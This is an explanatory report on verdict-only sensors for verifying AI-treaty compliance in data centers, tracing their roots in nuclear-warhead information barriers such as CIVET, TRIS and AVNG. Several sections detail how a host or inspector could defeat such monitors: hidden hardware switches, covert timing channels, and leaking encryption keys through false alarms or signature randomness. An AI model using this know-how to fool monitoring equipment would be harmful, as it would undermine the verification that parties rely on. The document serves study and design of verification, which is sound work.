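# Verdict-only sensors for monitoring AI data centers

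## What a verdict-only sensor is and what each side must trust

A verdict-only sensor measures something sensitive, processes the readings on the spot and releases only the type of result that the parties agreed on beforehand. Weapons laboratories developed the idea in the 1990s for detectors that could confirm the presence of a nuclear warhead without disclosing its design. Researchers now propose similar devices for data centers where companies and governments train and run AI models, so that rival states could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty.

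Suppose that two rival states agree to limit how much computation either may use to train an AI model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research nonprofit, have proposed an agreement like this, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts the scale of AI training. Verification is a key part of the plan because the parties do not trust each other. In our example, one of the two rival states declares a data center with 20,000 AI chips, the specialized processors (usually GPUs) on which large models are trained and run. The other state does not want to rely on the declaration alone, and the treaty lets it place a sensor in the building, such as a meter on the power lines or a device on the cables between the chips.

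The host is the state or company whose facility is being monitored, and the inspector is the party that relies on the result. Computer scientists call them the prover and the verifier. Harack, Trager and colleagues use the same terms in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford study, and note that some agreements put every state in both roles at once. This affects sensor design because, under such an agreement, a state must accept as host whatever it demands as inspector.

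### What raw readings would give away

The simplest arrangement would be to send the sensor's raw readings to the inspector's capital for analysis, but no host is likely to accept it. A device on the network cables copies the data that the chips exchange. During training, those data can include the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who copies them has the model without having paid for it. The same cables may also carry program code, training data and, once the model is in service, customers' questions and the answers they get. A power meter picks up far less. But the cluster's power draw rises and falls with each repeated step of training, so a detailed recording would show when large jobs start and stop and might help a specialist estimate how efficiently the host's code runs. It would also reveal something about the building's electrical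 and cooling systems, which would interest a saboteur.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, singles out models, data and code as the information that verification has to protect, above all from theft. According to Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, states fear that others will find vulnerabilities in their industrial or military systems, while companies fear revealing the insights that keep them ahead of competitors. The Oxford study assumes a harder case, in which intelligence agencies and armed forces use AI for secret work that a treaty may also have to cover. Harack and colleagues use the term "transparency-security tradeoff" for the resulting conflict, in which a state believes that the openness that would demonstrate its compliance will make it less secure.

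Sending a human inspector into the building does not remove the conflict, because people notice and remember things outside their assignment. Harack argues that software has an advantage here because both sides can read every byte of a program and confirm that it stores and transmits nothing beyond what the job requires. That argument is sound for the program, but the two sides are most likely to disagree over the hardware it runs on, which somebody made, shipped and installed.

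### Authentication and certification

A verdict-only sensor is useful only if the inspector can authenticate it and the host can certify it. Authentication is how the inspector gains confidence that the device measures the real chips, that it runs the agreed program and that a "compliant" result follows from the readings. Certification is how the host gains confidence that the device is safe to have in the building and reveals nothing beyond the agreed result. The terms come from nuclear arms control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's reading list *Information Protection & Information Barriers* describes the task as protecting sensitive information while still allowing the parties to certify and authenticate the equipment.

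In practice the two processes conflict, because each side distrusts a device that the other side supplied or was the last to handle. If the inspector supplies the sensor, the host has to worry about a concealed radio, or a memory that the inspector's technicians could read out at the next service visit. The host will therefore want to take the device apart and test it, perhaps for weeks. After that, the inspector has grounds for doubt, because the host's engineers could have swapped a component or added a hidden switch that forces a "compliant" result whenever they send a certain pattern down the power line. If the host supplies the sensor, the inspector has the same doubts from the start.

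The parties can reduce this problem by building a batch of identical devices together and drawing lots to decide which one goes into the data center and which ones each side takes home to dismantle. The random choice makes it risky to tamper with individual units, but it doesn't protect against a flaw that one side planted in the common design, because every unit would share it.

Both sides can examine the sensor as closely as they like before the first measurement. After that, it has held the host's secrets, so the host has good reason to keep it in the building or destroy it. The inspector must therefore complete most of its authentication beforehand and rely on seals, cameras or similar measures afterwards.

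Some features help one side at the expense of the other. A diagnostic port lets the inspector confirm which software is running, but it also gives data a way out. Encrypting the result stops the host from altering the message, but also from reading it. Certification can create a problem for the inspector, because it gives the host a right to study everything inside the device. Harack points out that a host who knows a test in detail can prepare computations that pass it while defying its purpose. A verdict-only sensor therefore cannot rely on a detection method that works only while the host does not understand it.

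### What the device may release

The designs proposed for AI data centers each release a chip count, a compute total or a compliance flag. Knowing what the treaty in the example limits helps explain how these results differ. Training produces a model by having chips work through a very large body of data and gradually adjust the model's weights. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as answers to customers' questions. Both consist of arithmetic, usually measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single operation on real numbers, such as an addition or multiplication.

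A chip count gives the inspector a ceiling on how much computation the host could have done. If each of the host's 20,000 chips can perform at most 10^15 FLOP per second, the data center could perform up to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Real workloads run below the peak rate. At a utilization (the share of the peak rate achieved) of 40 percent, the 90-day total is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the treaty limit is 10^26 FLOP, the inspector cannot clear the host from the chip count alone, because the ceiling is above the limit. The inspector could clear the host with a compute total, which estimates the work the chips actually did.

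Neither number separates training from inference. A host that ran 2 × 10^26 FLOP of inference would have broken no limit on training, yet its compute total would look like a violation. The third kind of result, a compliance flag, can avoid this problem because the device itself determines whether the chips' activity complied and releases only "compliant" or "not compliant". The flag is the smallest of the three outputs but the hardest for the inspector to check, because it depends on an assessment made inside a closed box. A chip count, by contrast, can be compared with purchase records or satellite images of the building.

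Two cryptographic tools recur in these designs. The first is the hash commitment. A standard program turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, typically of 256 bits. The same file always yields the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches it. A host can thus hand over the fingerprint of its records today, keep the records, and show them later under controlled conditions, with no chance of slipping in an altered version. (If an outsider could guess the contents, the host first mixes in a random number, so that the outsider cannot test guesses against the fingerprint.)

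The second tool is the zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In a textbook example, a color-blind person holds two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to them. A friend claims that the colors differ. The holder hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or leaves them as they are, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A friend who was bluffing would have about a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the holder is convinced that the colors differ but still does not know which ball is red. Similarly, a host could in principle prove that the records of a training run add up to less than the limit without showing the records. The proof would not establish that the records match what the chips actually did, but a sensor is one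 way to check that.

None of the three outputs can answer some questions. A sensor in a declared data center provides no evidence about a hidden one, so Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared facilities as a separate task. They also caution that a state could verify perfectly that a model's training stayed under a limit on operations and still not know whether the limit addresses the danger that prompted it.

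### How much a small output can leak

A yes/no flag carries at most one bit of information, so a device that releases one every hour can convey at most 8,760 bits a year, or about one kilobyte. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Smuggling it out through the hourly flags would take roughly 1.8 billion years, so they are far too slow to be a practical way to steal the weights.

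A rigged device could still leak short secrets such as encryption keys, which are commonly 256 bits long. At one bit per hour, it could send a key in less than eleven days, and the 8,760 bits it sends in a year could hold about 34 keys. If the inspector's intelligence service already has an encrypted copy of the host's weights, the key to that copy may be all it needs to decrypt them.

A rigged device could leak a full 256-bit key with only about one false alarm a fortnight. A single false alarm can fall in any of the year's 8,760 hours, so its timing alone carries about 13 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 8,760), and there are more than 2^256 ways to place 27 false alarms in a year. A host that keeps to the treaty expects almost every result to be "compliant" and would remove a device that raised the alarm every other hour, but it might mistake such rare alarms for malfunctions.

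The host can lower the bound by agreeing to fewer results. One flag a week makes 52 bits a year, so leaking a 256-bit key would take almost five years, but a violation might also run for a week before any flag could show it. Richer outputs raise the bound. An hourly compute total with four digits carries up to 13 bits, or well over 100,000 bits in a year, and even honest totals would let the inspector see when the host's computing rises and falls. The parties should also fix the question in advance, because an inspector free to choose the questions could single out one possibility among a million with twenty yes/no answers.

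These figures count only the official output. A covert channel is a hidden way to send information through timing, signal shape, errors or the choice of outputs. The well-placed false alarms above are one example, but timing can carry much more. If the device can send its hourly flag at any second within the hour, the choice of second carries up to 11.8 bits, nearly twelve times as much as the flag itself. Over a year this adds about 103,000 bits, or some 400 keys.

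A host can close the timing channel with a relay that collects the flag, discards the details of its arrival and passes on only a yes or no at a set time. The inspector must then trust a relay that belongs to the host and could turn a no into a yes. The usual remedy is for the device to attach a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message. But many signature schemes include a fresh random number in every signature. A rigged device could replace that number with a stolen 256-bit key, and an inspector who knew the device's signing key could recover the stolen key. One signed flag might then leak as much as 256 unsigned ones. Some schemes don't allow this substitution, but the host would have to confirm that the device really uses one, which again requires certification.

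### Where AI verification stands in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no AI agreement publicly known to be in force uses verdict-only sensors. Official talks between the United States and China have not come close to proposing them, at least in public. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that Beijing presented a government dialogue on AI as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, when Washington had issued no matching statement. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

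That dialogue has a modest agenda. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up a channel for alerts about serious incidents. None of these aims requires either side to let in the other's equipment. Even the alert channel was not yet operational in mid-November, and senior officials were still relying largely on direct contact, according to Reuters in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

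After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is unclear from the two leaders' public positions how much further they would go. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to a Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, a step that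 China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed.

Within the United States, the Trump administration has a separate accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the accord relies on internal teams, board committees and external auditors, with first deadlines on December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027. These auditors work for the companies that hire them, whereas a verdict-only sensor is a device that a rival power has to trust.

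Researchers have gone further than the diplomats. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western scholars, discusses how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into specific, checkable claims, and describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity. In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data center computation were not yet verifiable but would be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues reached a compatible view of external devices such as power sensors and network taps. They judged that engineers could retrofit some of these to existing chips, but that a determined state could probably circumvent them until research makes substantial progress.

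*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the small group of people doing that engineering. One member is Amodo, a hardware firm. Its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* is a useful source, though the firm has a stake in the field. The post reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on July 28, 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodo is building a pilot that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes parts of the work, and it also has projects on power analysis and on wiping memory. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a red team (a group that tries to defeat the equipment) controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. A government that Amodo does not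 name pays for the red team, and there is little public information about who funds the rest of the field.

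## The first warhead information barriers: CIVET, TRIS and AVNG

American weapons laboratories were building verdict-only sensors for nuclear warheads more than thirty years before the current pilots for AI chips. START and New START, the main US-Russian treaties on long-range nuclear arms, did not use such sensors. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues note in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance* that inspectors under both treaties used radiation detectors only to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. They did not measure actual warheads. A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would need more than this, because an inspector who sees only a closed container cannot tell a warhead from a dummy of the same weight.

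A radiation detector can tell them apart, but it also reveals details of a warhead's design. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, and the detector sorts them into a spectrum, which is a count of the rays at each energy. The positions of the peaks show which isotopes (variants of an element that differ in mass) are inside, and the heights of the peaks show their proportions. Materials around the plutonium absorb more of the low-energy rays than of the high-energy ones, so the spectrum also gives a specialist clues about the rest of the design. Nuclear states therefore keep these spectra secret. To protect them, the laboratories developed the information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that keeps the spectrum inside the device and releases only an agreed answer.

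### Attributes and templates

Designers used two methods to turn a secret spectrum into a yes-or-no answer. In the attribute method, the device checks whether the item passes thresholds the parties agreed on in advance, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. In the template method, it compares the item's radiation with a stored measurement of a reference item of the same type.

Nobody needs a secret object to set up a device that measures attributes, and the inspector can check it on ordinary plutonium of known mass and composition. But the thresholds have to be loose enough to reveal little about any particular weapon, so objects other than warheads can pass too. For example, a plain canister with enough weapon-grade plutonium would pass all three attribute tests used in the AVNG system described below.

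A template is harder to fool with a lump of metal, because the substitute has to resemble a particular weapon. But if the host supplies a dummy as the reference item when the template is recorded, every later copy of that dummy will match. The template is also secret, so the host will want to keep it, while the inspector needs assurance that nobody has replaced it.

Even a yes/no answer can reveal a secret if the parties choose the wrong threshold, so the host has to certify the thresholds as well as the equipment. Reinhardt and colleagues simulated an item that contained cesium-137 and one of two other isotopes, and the host wanted to hide which one. The two versions produced about 1,510 and 1,450 counts per second. The simulated barrier reported "valid" if the rate fell within an agreed range. At one setting of the range, the answer could reveal nearly 0.8 of a possible 1 bit about the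 hidden isotope. A narrower range revealed very little and still gave the inspector useful evidence that the item was genuine.

### CIVET

Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York built CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) in the early 1990s. The laboratory had first proposed taking less revealing radiographs of containers, but the project soon switched to gamma-ray spectra. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) explains that the designers combined a high-purity germanium detector, which resolves fine detail in the spectrum, with a computer that an outsider could inspect almost completely. The system gave the inspector a simple go or no-go result.

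The computer used an 80186 processor, a simple chip whose full specification was open to inspection, down to the pattern of metal on the silicon. It had no operating system and none of a desktop computer's built-in start-up software. Its only memory was four removable cards. One held the agreed program, and another was working memory for the spectrum. The inspector supplied the third, a security card with a check code for each word of the program, and the board would not run any word that did not match its code. The host controlled the fourth, which held the template, but the board could read it only by using data on the inspector's card.

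Each side would compile the published source code separately with the same version of the compiler and compare the two results byte by byte, to confirm that the program card matched the source. The check during operation was weaker because each 16-bit word of the program had a code of at most eight bits, so on average at least 256 different words shared the same code. The check would catch accidental changes and crude substitutions, but a forger who knew the algorithm could look for replacement words that passed.

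*Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999) reports that American agencies tried CIVET on warheads and warhead components in exercises and demonstrations. A Russian team led by the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics later examined the design, and Vanier and colleagues report the team's findings. The Russians liked the simple hardware, the detailed documentation and the absence of an operating system. They were less comfortable with the commercial software libraries and compilers, because no description of their contents was available. They also wanted better protection against electromagnetic and ionizing radiation.

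The same study examined ways to cheat a plutonium detector of this kind. A cheater could swap the object or irradiate the detector through the floor with a hidden source. A memory chip could be disguised as a capacitor, and a radioactive label on the container could trigger a false result in rigged software. Some of the proposed remedies were simple, such as measuring the voltage in a circuit after switching off the power to find a hidden battery. Others were more awkward, such as requiring special clothing for everyone in the room and checking their eyeglasses and hearing aids.

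### TRIS

Sandia National Laboratories, in New Mexico, concentrated on templates. Since 1994 its equipment had helped the Pantex plant in Texas confirm the identity of stored plutonium cores by comparing their spectra. The owner was checking its own stock, so it had nothing to hide from the operator. In 1997 Sandia demonstrated a version for arms control at Los Alamos and Pantex. It matched templates without displaying secrets, but it ran on a laptop, which is hard to inspect, and had no protection against tampering.

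*Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes the successor, TRIS. It used a sodium iodide detector, which gives a coarser spectrum than a germanium detector. The device first measured the background radiation and calibrated itself on a small thorium source. It then measured the reference item, compressed the spectrum into 17 energy groups, subtracted the background and stored the 17 results with their uncertainties as the template.

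At an inspection, TRIS measured the new item in the same way. For each energy group, it took the difference between the item's value x and the template's value t, squared it and divided it by the variance σ², the square of the expected uncertainty. The average of (x − t)²/σ² over the groups is essentially the reduced chi-square statistic. It should be about 1 if the two measurements differ only by chance. TRIS confirmed a match if the value was below 4, which allows typical differences of up to about twice the expected uncertainty. The designers had already widened the uncertainties to allow for normal variation between weapons of the same type. A higher threshold makes it less likely that a genuine item will be rejected but more likely that an imitation will be accepted.

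A "red" computer handled the secret spectrum, and a "black" computer controlled the inspector's small keypad and display. A steel plate almost a centimeter thick separated them, and they communicated by light through pinholes in the plate. Once a secret measurement began, the red computer could send only whole numbers that stood for fixed messages. The black computer looked up each number and displayed the corresponding text, so a single fault on the red side could not put the spectrum on the screen.

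Sandia assumed that the host would supply the equipment, because protecting the secret came first. This made the inspector's job harder than under earlier treaties, when inspectors brought their own detectors. To check the software, the inspector entered a numerical key, and TRIS combined the key with its stored software to produce a fingerprint. The inspector compared it with the fingerprint that a trusted copy of the software produced from the same key. If the host did not know the key in advance, it could not store the right fingerprint. But a rigged processor with spare memory could have kept a clean copy of the software for this test and run a different program during the measurement, so the inspector could rely on the test only if the hardware was trustworthy.

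The two sides protected the template with a digital signature. Each supplied a random number, and TRIS used both to generate the signing key, so neither side could work out the key alone and forge a template. The key disappeared when TRIS lost power. The case was a welded steel canister. A scanner could identify it in about ten minutes from the random crystal patterns in its welds, and could also find holes too small to see.

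Seager and colleagues report no trial of TRIS itself on warheads. They acknowledge one weak point, a commercial analyzer outside the steel case that converted the detector's signals into a spectrum. They planned to replace it with a simpler one inside the case. Weber, Strother and colleagues identify another weak point in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, a programmable logic chip containing data that the software check did not cover.

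### AVNG and the Trilateral Initiative

AVNG came out of the Trilateral Initiative, on which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked from 1996 to 2002. The initiative was meant to let the IAEA verify plutonium from the two countries' weapons programs. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue et al., 2001) lists three attributes that the experts had agreed on. The container had to hold plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be below 0.1, and the mass of plutonium had to exceed a threshold, which the parties had not yet set.

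American laboratories built two prototypes. They showed one to the trilateral partners at Los Alamos in June 1999 and demonstrated the other, with six attributes, to a Russian delegation the following summer. Both had intermittent faults that appeared only when the barrier was closed. The closed prototypes gave no diagnostic information, so the engineers spent a long time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested a private display of error codes for the host, with a one-way link so that the host could not interfere through it.

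The Russian institute VNIIEF, in the closed city of Sarov, then built AVNG under a contract with Los Alamos. By this time, the parties had set the mass threshold at 2 kilograms. A germanium detector found plutonium by its characteristic gamma rays and measured the isotope ratio in a narrow band near 640 keV. The ratio matters because weapon-grade plutonium contains little plutonium-240. To estimate mass, AVNG counted neutrons with 164 tubes of helium-3 gas around the container. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously and releases neutrons in bursts. The pattern of bursts indicates how much plutonium-240 is present, and the isotope ratio then gives the total plutonium mass. The display had a red and a green lamp for each attribute (Razinkov, Livke and colleagues, *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG*).

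AVNG had an open mode, in which observers could see the full data from unclassified plutonium, and a secure mode, in which they saw only the lamps. Two grooves in the side of a container marked its contents as unclassified, and without them AVNG could not switch to open mode. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes a control computer that read the sensors for the grooves and the doors, and a separate measurement computer that analyzed the radiation. Data could pass only from the measurement computer to the control computer, so the official design gave the measurement computer no signal that would let it treat tests and real inspections differently. If anyone opened a door in secure mode, a "security watchdog" cut the power, which erased the readings.

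VNIIEF demonstrated AVNG over three days in June 2009. The American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area, followed the work by telephone in the mornings and watched a video of it in the afternoons. To check that the video was genuine, they handed over an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the recording. They also asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera. These checks gave good evidence that the filmed work took place that day, but they could not show what was inside the electronics.

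*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) reports that the lamps showed the correct result in every measurement. The table lists the expected answers for each plutonium source, based on its certified mass and composition, and the modes in which the operators measured it.

| Source | Plutonium present | Ratio below 0.1 | More than 2 kg | Measurements reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
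| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | No | Open mode |
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open mode |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Yes | No | No | Open and secure modes |
| 2 kg, ratio 0.10 | Yes | At the threshold | At the threshold | None |

The operators also tested an imitation source without plutonium. For the secure measurement, they filled in a groove on the 1-kilogram container so that AVNG would treat it as secret. AVNG also shut itself down properly when the team opened a door, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power. These tests are solid evidence that the barrier worked as designed, but Kondratov and colleagues describe only one measurement in secure mode. The source they used should fail two of the three attributes, so the demonstration did not show a full pass in the mode a treaty would use. They also report no measurement of the source at the thresholds, where errors would be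 most likely.

### The authentication toolkit

By 2007 the laboratories had a fairly standard set of measures for authenticating such devices. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) recommends buying parts anonymously, known as a blind buy, so that an adversary does not know which chips to alter. Tolk recommends buying compilers the same way, since a rigged compiler can add hidden functions to a program even if the source code has none. He also recommends buying enough critical chips from a single production lot to last for the whole inspection program.

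The inspector then examines the source code of all the software and uses X-rays and microscopes to compare the hardware with a trusted "golden copy". Before use, a cryptographic check like the one in TRIS can confirm that the installed software matches the version the inspector reviewed. Seals and tamper-indicating cases are supposed to show whether anyone has altered the device since the inspection.

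The chance that random selection catches an altered copy depends on how many copies the inspector can dismantle. Suppose the host supplies ten copies, and the inspector randomly picks one for use and dismantles the other nine. If the host has altered one copy and dismantling it would reveal the change, it goes undetected only if the inspector picks it for use, a one in ten chance. If the host has altered two or more, the inspector will dismantle at least one of them.

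The inspector's odds are worse if they can tear down only one of the nine remaining copies. If the host alters five of the ten, there is a 5/10 chance that the inspector uses an altered copy and then a 5/9 chance that the inspector tears down an unaltered one, so the host succeeds about 28 percent of the time. The draw does not expose a flaw that all ten copies share, and tearing down more copies does not help if the examination method misses the flaw.

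*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* (MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, 2010) warns against treating random selection as a panacea. The method lets inspectors examine a copy of the equipment in their own laboratory, where they have time to reverse-engineer it, but it works only if both that copy and the one in use remain unchanged after the draw. That is hard to guarantee for a large machine deep inside the host's territory. The paper suggests building detectors from small modules, which are cheaper to duplicate and easier to carry home, though modules that are too small are easier to lose track of.

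Tests on known sources can show that a device is accurate. For AVNG, Russian facilities made and certified the plutonium sources, American experts checked the data from separate acceptance measurements, and seals then linked each source to its container. But Tolk stresses that such tests will not detect a "hidden switch" that alters the result only in actual use. AVNG's one-way link removed one obvious trigger for a switch. Others remain possible because a test source and a warhead have different spectra, so a rigged program could detect the test from the radiation itself.

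### Why authentication became the hard part

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), from Los Alamos, proposes a compromise over who examines the device last. The host certifies several copies of a jointly developed device, and the inspector then draws one for use and at least one to take home. Both sides then jointly test the copy drawn for use.

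The host is therefore the last to examine the actual device in private, while the inspector has to rely on a twin. The host's task is also easier because the device stays in the host's own guarded building, where the host can add shielding or refuse to let anything leave. The inspector has to keep track of equipment in a place that the other side controls. MacArthur and colleagues note that joint tests will not fully remove this disadvantage, because the host owns the kilograms of plutonium that a test requires. They could not see how an inspector would place a test source in the device without the host knowing which source it was. An electronic pulse generator could imitate the detector's signals instead, but this would leave the detector untested.

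The paper argues that the arrangement is fairer than it looks. Most treaties are reciprocal, so a host that exploits its position can expect the same treatment when it becomes the inspector, and either side can veto a design. But the paper assumes that both parties are committed to the agreement, which limits how far its procedure can reassure a state that suspects its rival of signing in bad faith.

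Hidden switches in the hardware are the hardest problem to solve. Engineers from VNIITF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute, and Sandia's Keith Tolk proposed a purpose-built computer for information barriers in *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007). They divide a hidden switch into a mechanism that alters the result and a hidden channel that activates it. They argue that inspectors with complete documentation can find such a mechanism in software by examining the program down to single processor instructions. Documentation offers no such assurance for a chip, because it does not show what the factory actually built into the silicon.

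Their design tried to reduce what the two sides had to accept without checking. The circuit boards would have only two layers, so that every connection would be visible without X-rays. The engineers would buy chips on the open market from different makers and choose types with a standard test port, which lets a technician check the connections without damaging the board. Shielding and electronic noise would block signals that might activate a switch. They preferred a digital signal processor, a chip made for calculations on measurements, to a general-purpose processor because it needs fewer supporting chips.

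They rejected PC-104 boards, which are compact commercial computer boards that have many layers and run operating systems. TRIS, which Tolk had helped to develop, used boards of this kind. Kryukov and colleagues concluded that off-the-shelf hardware was unsuitable. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) similarly found that a U.S. system built between 2005 and 2008 with as many commercial parts as possible was easier to construct but harder to authenticate.

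A custom device has its own drawback, because the other side may distrust whoever designs and manufactures it more than a commercial supplier that never knew who the customer was. The UK-Norway barrier and a detector based on the old 6502 chip were later attempts to find hardware that both sides could accept. In 2018, Benz and Tolk wrote in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* that satisfying both sides at once remained a challenge, and was harder when the equipment contained programmable devices. Padilla, Siefert and colleagues at Sandia likewise consider building a barrier that an inspector can authenticate to be the central problem in warhead verification.

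There is no public record of any state using CIVET, TRIS or AVNG to verify compliance with a treaty in force. The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 without putting an inspection system into operation, seven years before AVNG was demonstrated in Sarov. Sandia has continued to develop TRIS. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with the red and black computers in separate cases and circuit boards turned so that inspectors can X-ray them more easily. This version is still intended for "arms-control or treaty verification scenarios".

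## Later attempts at equipment both sides can trust

The early barriers protected the host's secrets fairly well but gave the inspector much less assurance. Karpius and Williams complain in *Designing minimum functionality AMS hardware* that most designers treated authentication as an afterthought and then ran into serious practical problems. Since 2007, other teams have tried designing the device jointly, building it from very old chips, dividing its supply between the two sides, and keeping electronics away from the secret altogether.

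### Joint design in Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007. Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping Norway acquire them. The team therefore designed its first prototypes to detect cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in for plutonium. According to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*, using cobalt-60 let both sides discuss every technical problem freely.

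The prototypes had their first field test in June 2009, in an exercise that *Semiannual Technical Summary* (Mykkeltveit, 2012) describes in detail. The countries swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear state called Torland and Britain sending inspectors from a non-nuclear state called Luvania. Over several days, Torland took apart a mock bomb with a cobalt-60 source inside. After each stage, the inspectors watched a host technician use the barrier to confirm that the source was still in its declared container. They then checked the other containers with ordinary radiation detectors to make sure nothing radioactive was leaving in them.

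The host supplied all the equipment in the high-security area, and the players assumed that both sides had already authenticated and certified it, so the exercise skipped the step that had troubled the earlier projects. To check the seals, the inspectors glued glitter onto each one in a random pattern, photographed it, and later used their own software outside the secure area to compare the photographs. They had no comparable way to check the barrier. The host had problems too, because the inspectors sometimes outnumbered its staff and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

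In December 2010, the two countries took their real-life roles at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, with Britain as host and Norway as inspector. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a working paper by both countries for a treaty conference, reports that security rules prevented the British hosts from describing their containers or handing over plans of the building. The Norwegian inspectors could not judge how easily the host might defeat the seals or fool the radiation detector, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy. Even a perfectly trustworthy barrier would not have solved this problem, because the host controlled everything around it.

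Meanwhile, the team adapted the barrier to plutonium. The resulting battery-powered unit, built from standard commercial parts, tested whether the proportion of plutonium-239 exceeded an agreed threshold. The team wrote the software twice, in Ada and in assembly code, to learn which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is a programming language that people can read fairly easily, but a compiler has to translate it for the processor. Assembly code corresponds almost line by line to the processor's instructions, so an inspector can check the translation more directly, but the program is longer and harder to follow.

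In 2012, the team tested the barrier on plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards body, present. The team then improved the analysis and tested it in 2014 on internationally recognized plutonium standards. Norway and the United Kingdom still describe the device as a research tool that would be hard to use in real inspections. They used the tests to estimate how often the device gives a wrong answer in the laboratory, but had not settled how to interpret a result when the container's contents are unknown.

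If the device wrongly fails one genuine warhead in a hundred, an inspector who measures 200 genuine warheads has an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, so the treaty needs a rule for telling errors from fraud. Letting the host repeat a failed measurement would help an honest host, but also a cheat. A dummy with a 5 percent chance of passing each measurement would have about a 14 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

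Joint design did not guarantee a sound analysis either. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, re-examined data from the development tests. Their preliminary results showed discrepancies in how the program fitted peaks in the gamma spectrum, and they concluded that it did not account well enough for background radiation. They could find these weaknesses because the initiative had published its algorithm.

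The project is good evidence that a nuclear and a non-nuclear state can design a barrier together without exchanging weapons secrets. It is weaker evidence that rivals could do the same, because Britain and Norway are NATO allies and neither had much reason to sabotage the device.

### A detector built around a 1970s processor

Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser looked for a processor that neither side could plausibly have sabotaged. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a detector built around the 6502, a 1970s chip used in many early home computers. The prototype, IBX II, uses an Apple IIe from the early 1980s.

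The chip's age helps protect against sabotage, because anyone who altered it forty years ago would have had to anticipate a warhead detector whose hardware and software did not yet exist. The chip also has little room for hidden functions. It has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a current processor, and runs at about 1 MHz. Enthusiasts have photographed its circuitry, reconstructed the complete circuit diagram and built a working transistor-level replica. Kütt and Glaser suggest that no other microprocessor may be as well understood.

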